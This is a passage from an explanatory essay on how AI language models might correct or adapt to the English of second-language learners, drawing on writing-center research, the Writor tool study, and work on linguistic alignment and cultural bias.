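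When a learner gives no context, the best reply is probably a correction followed by a short description of usage. A model could reply, "Write 'discuss the plan'. Most teachers and examiners count 'discuss about' as a mistake, although many people who use English as a second language say it." This is about as long as Oxford's note and gives similar information. A beginner can stop after the first sentence, while a professional can read on to learn how others may judge the phrase. For "do the needful", the model could say that the phrase is normal in Indian business English, but that readers elsewhere will find the request clearer if the writer names the action.

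But the description has to be true. A false statement that Canadians say "discuss about" would be worse than none. A model can describe common phrases fairly reliably because people have written a lot about them. For rarer ones, it should check a dictionary or corpus and link to what it finds.

Some teachers would prefer a model that supplies no wording. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, took this approach from university writing centers, where students discuss their drafts with tutors. American writing centers mostly cleaned up students' papers in the 1940s, but about forty years later they began to concentrate on developing the writer, and tutors learned to react as readers and explain their reasons instead of making corrections. Of the ten tutors Liu and colleagues interviewed, six stressed keeping students' original meaning and personal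 characteristics.

The researchers then built Writor, a tool that comments on a draft and discusses it without producing text to copy. They asked 30 writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers to review it. These experts considered its feedback at least as good as commercial chatbots' feedback, but thought it lacked the depth of human teaching. The educators who were most skeptical of AI liked it best. The review did not test whether students learned more from it.

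This method would frustrate a learner who asks about "discuss about". If the only feedback were that "about" was surprising, she could not work out the rule by thinking harder, because nothing else she knows about English would reveal it. The method works better for questions of tone. A learner told that a busy supervisor might feel rushed by her email gets information she lacked and can choose her own words. But this is only the model's prediction, and an actual supervisor might not mind.

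### Whether a model should adapt to the user's English

People tend to pick up each other's words and sentence patterns in conversation. Psycholinguists call this alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. In *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) ask whether models should do the same with their users, including people who are using a second language.

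The main argument for models using familiar words and shorter sentences with second-language speakers is that it would make communication easier. In one experiment, people looked at pictures while they heard a sentence that led up to the word "cloud". Native and second-language speakers of English both looked at the cloud before hearing the word, but the second-language speakers took longer. Simpler wording might leave them more attention for the content.

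If the model does not adapt to its users, they may adapt to it. Knoeferle and colleagues cite research in which people aligned more with a computer than with a person, especially when they believed the computer was simple. They worry that users will converge on a style averaged from many texts and lose some of their own variety, though they say this might be acceptable when a person talks to a machine. But the podcast studies suggest that words models favor also turn up when people talk to each other.

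A chatbot should not imitate a learner's English when she is practicing. She needs to see English a little better than her own, and if the chatbot starts to say "discuss about", it will confirm her mistake. The learners of Mandarin picked up correct patterns from what they read, and learners might well pick up incorrect ones in the same way.

Adapting to a user also means guessing what kind of English she wants, and people do this clumsily too. Knoeferle and colleagues describe a study in which native speakers of German spoke more slowly to non-native speakers, regardless of the listeners' proficiency. OpenAI warned against similar assumptions in its 2025 Spec. If a user in traditional dress asked for dinner recipes, the model was not supposed to suggest dishes from the culture it inferred. In speech, it was not supposed to adopt a Nepalese accent just because a user asked about Mount Everest,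 though it could use one if the user requested it.

These rules are compatible with allowing models to match a user's casual tone. Someone who writes "yooooooooo" has shown how she would like to talk. A model has no such evidence that a Nepalese user wants to hear an imitation of Nepalese English, and she might find it insulting.

Models may also adapt least accurately to the people who differ most from the typical author of their training text. AlKhamissi and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Knoeferle and colleagues, compared models' answers to a values survey with those of people in Egypt and the United States. The models matched Americans better than Egyptians, and people of higher social class and education better than others. The survey measured opinions, so the result may not carry over to language. But a model trained on more text by Egyptian professors than by Egyptian shopkeepers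 will probably imitate the professors' English better.

Some of the disagreement disappears if a model can adapt to a variety of English without imitating it. A model can understand "hand phone" and leave it in a student's essay without writing Korean English itself. People with international colleagues often do this. An American who gets an email from Delhi asking her to "do the needful" can do what is needed without correcting the phrase or using it in her reply.

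Knoeferle and colleagues suggest letting users choose how far a model adapts. It could act as a language teacher and keep to a chosen variety and register, or act as a conversation partner and move toward the user's way of talking. A learner could then have her mistakes corrected while she practices for an exam and chat without interruption in the evening. The default would still matter for everyone who never chooses. Many Word users never learned to switch off its grammar checker, even though its green lines were easier to notice than a model's influence on style.
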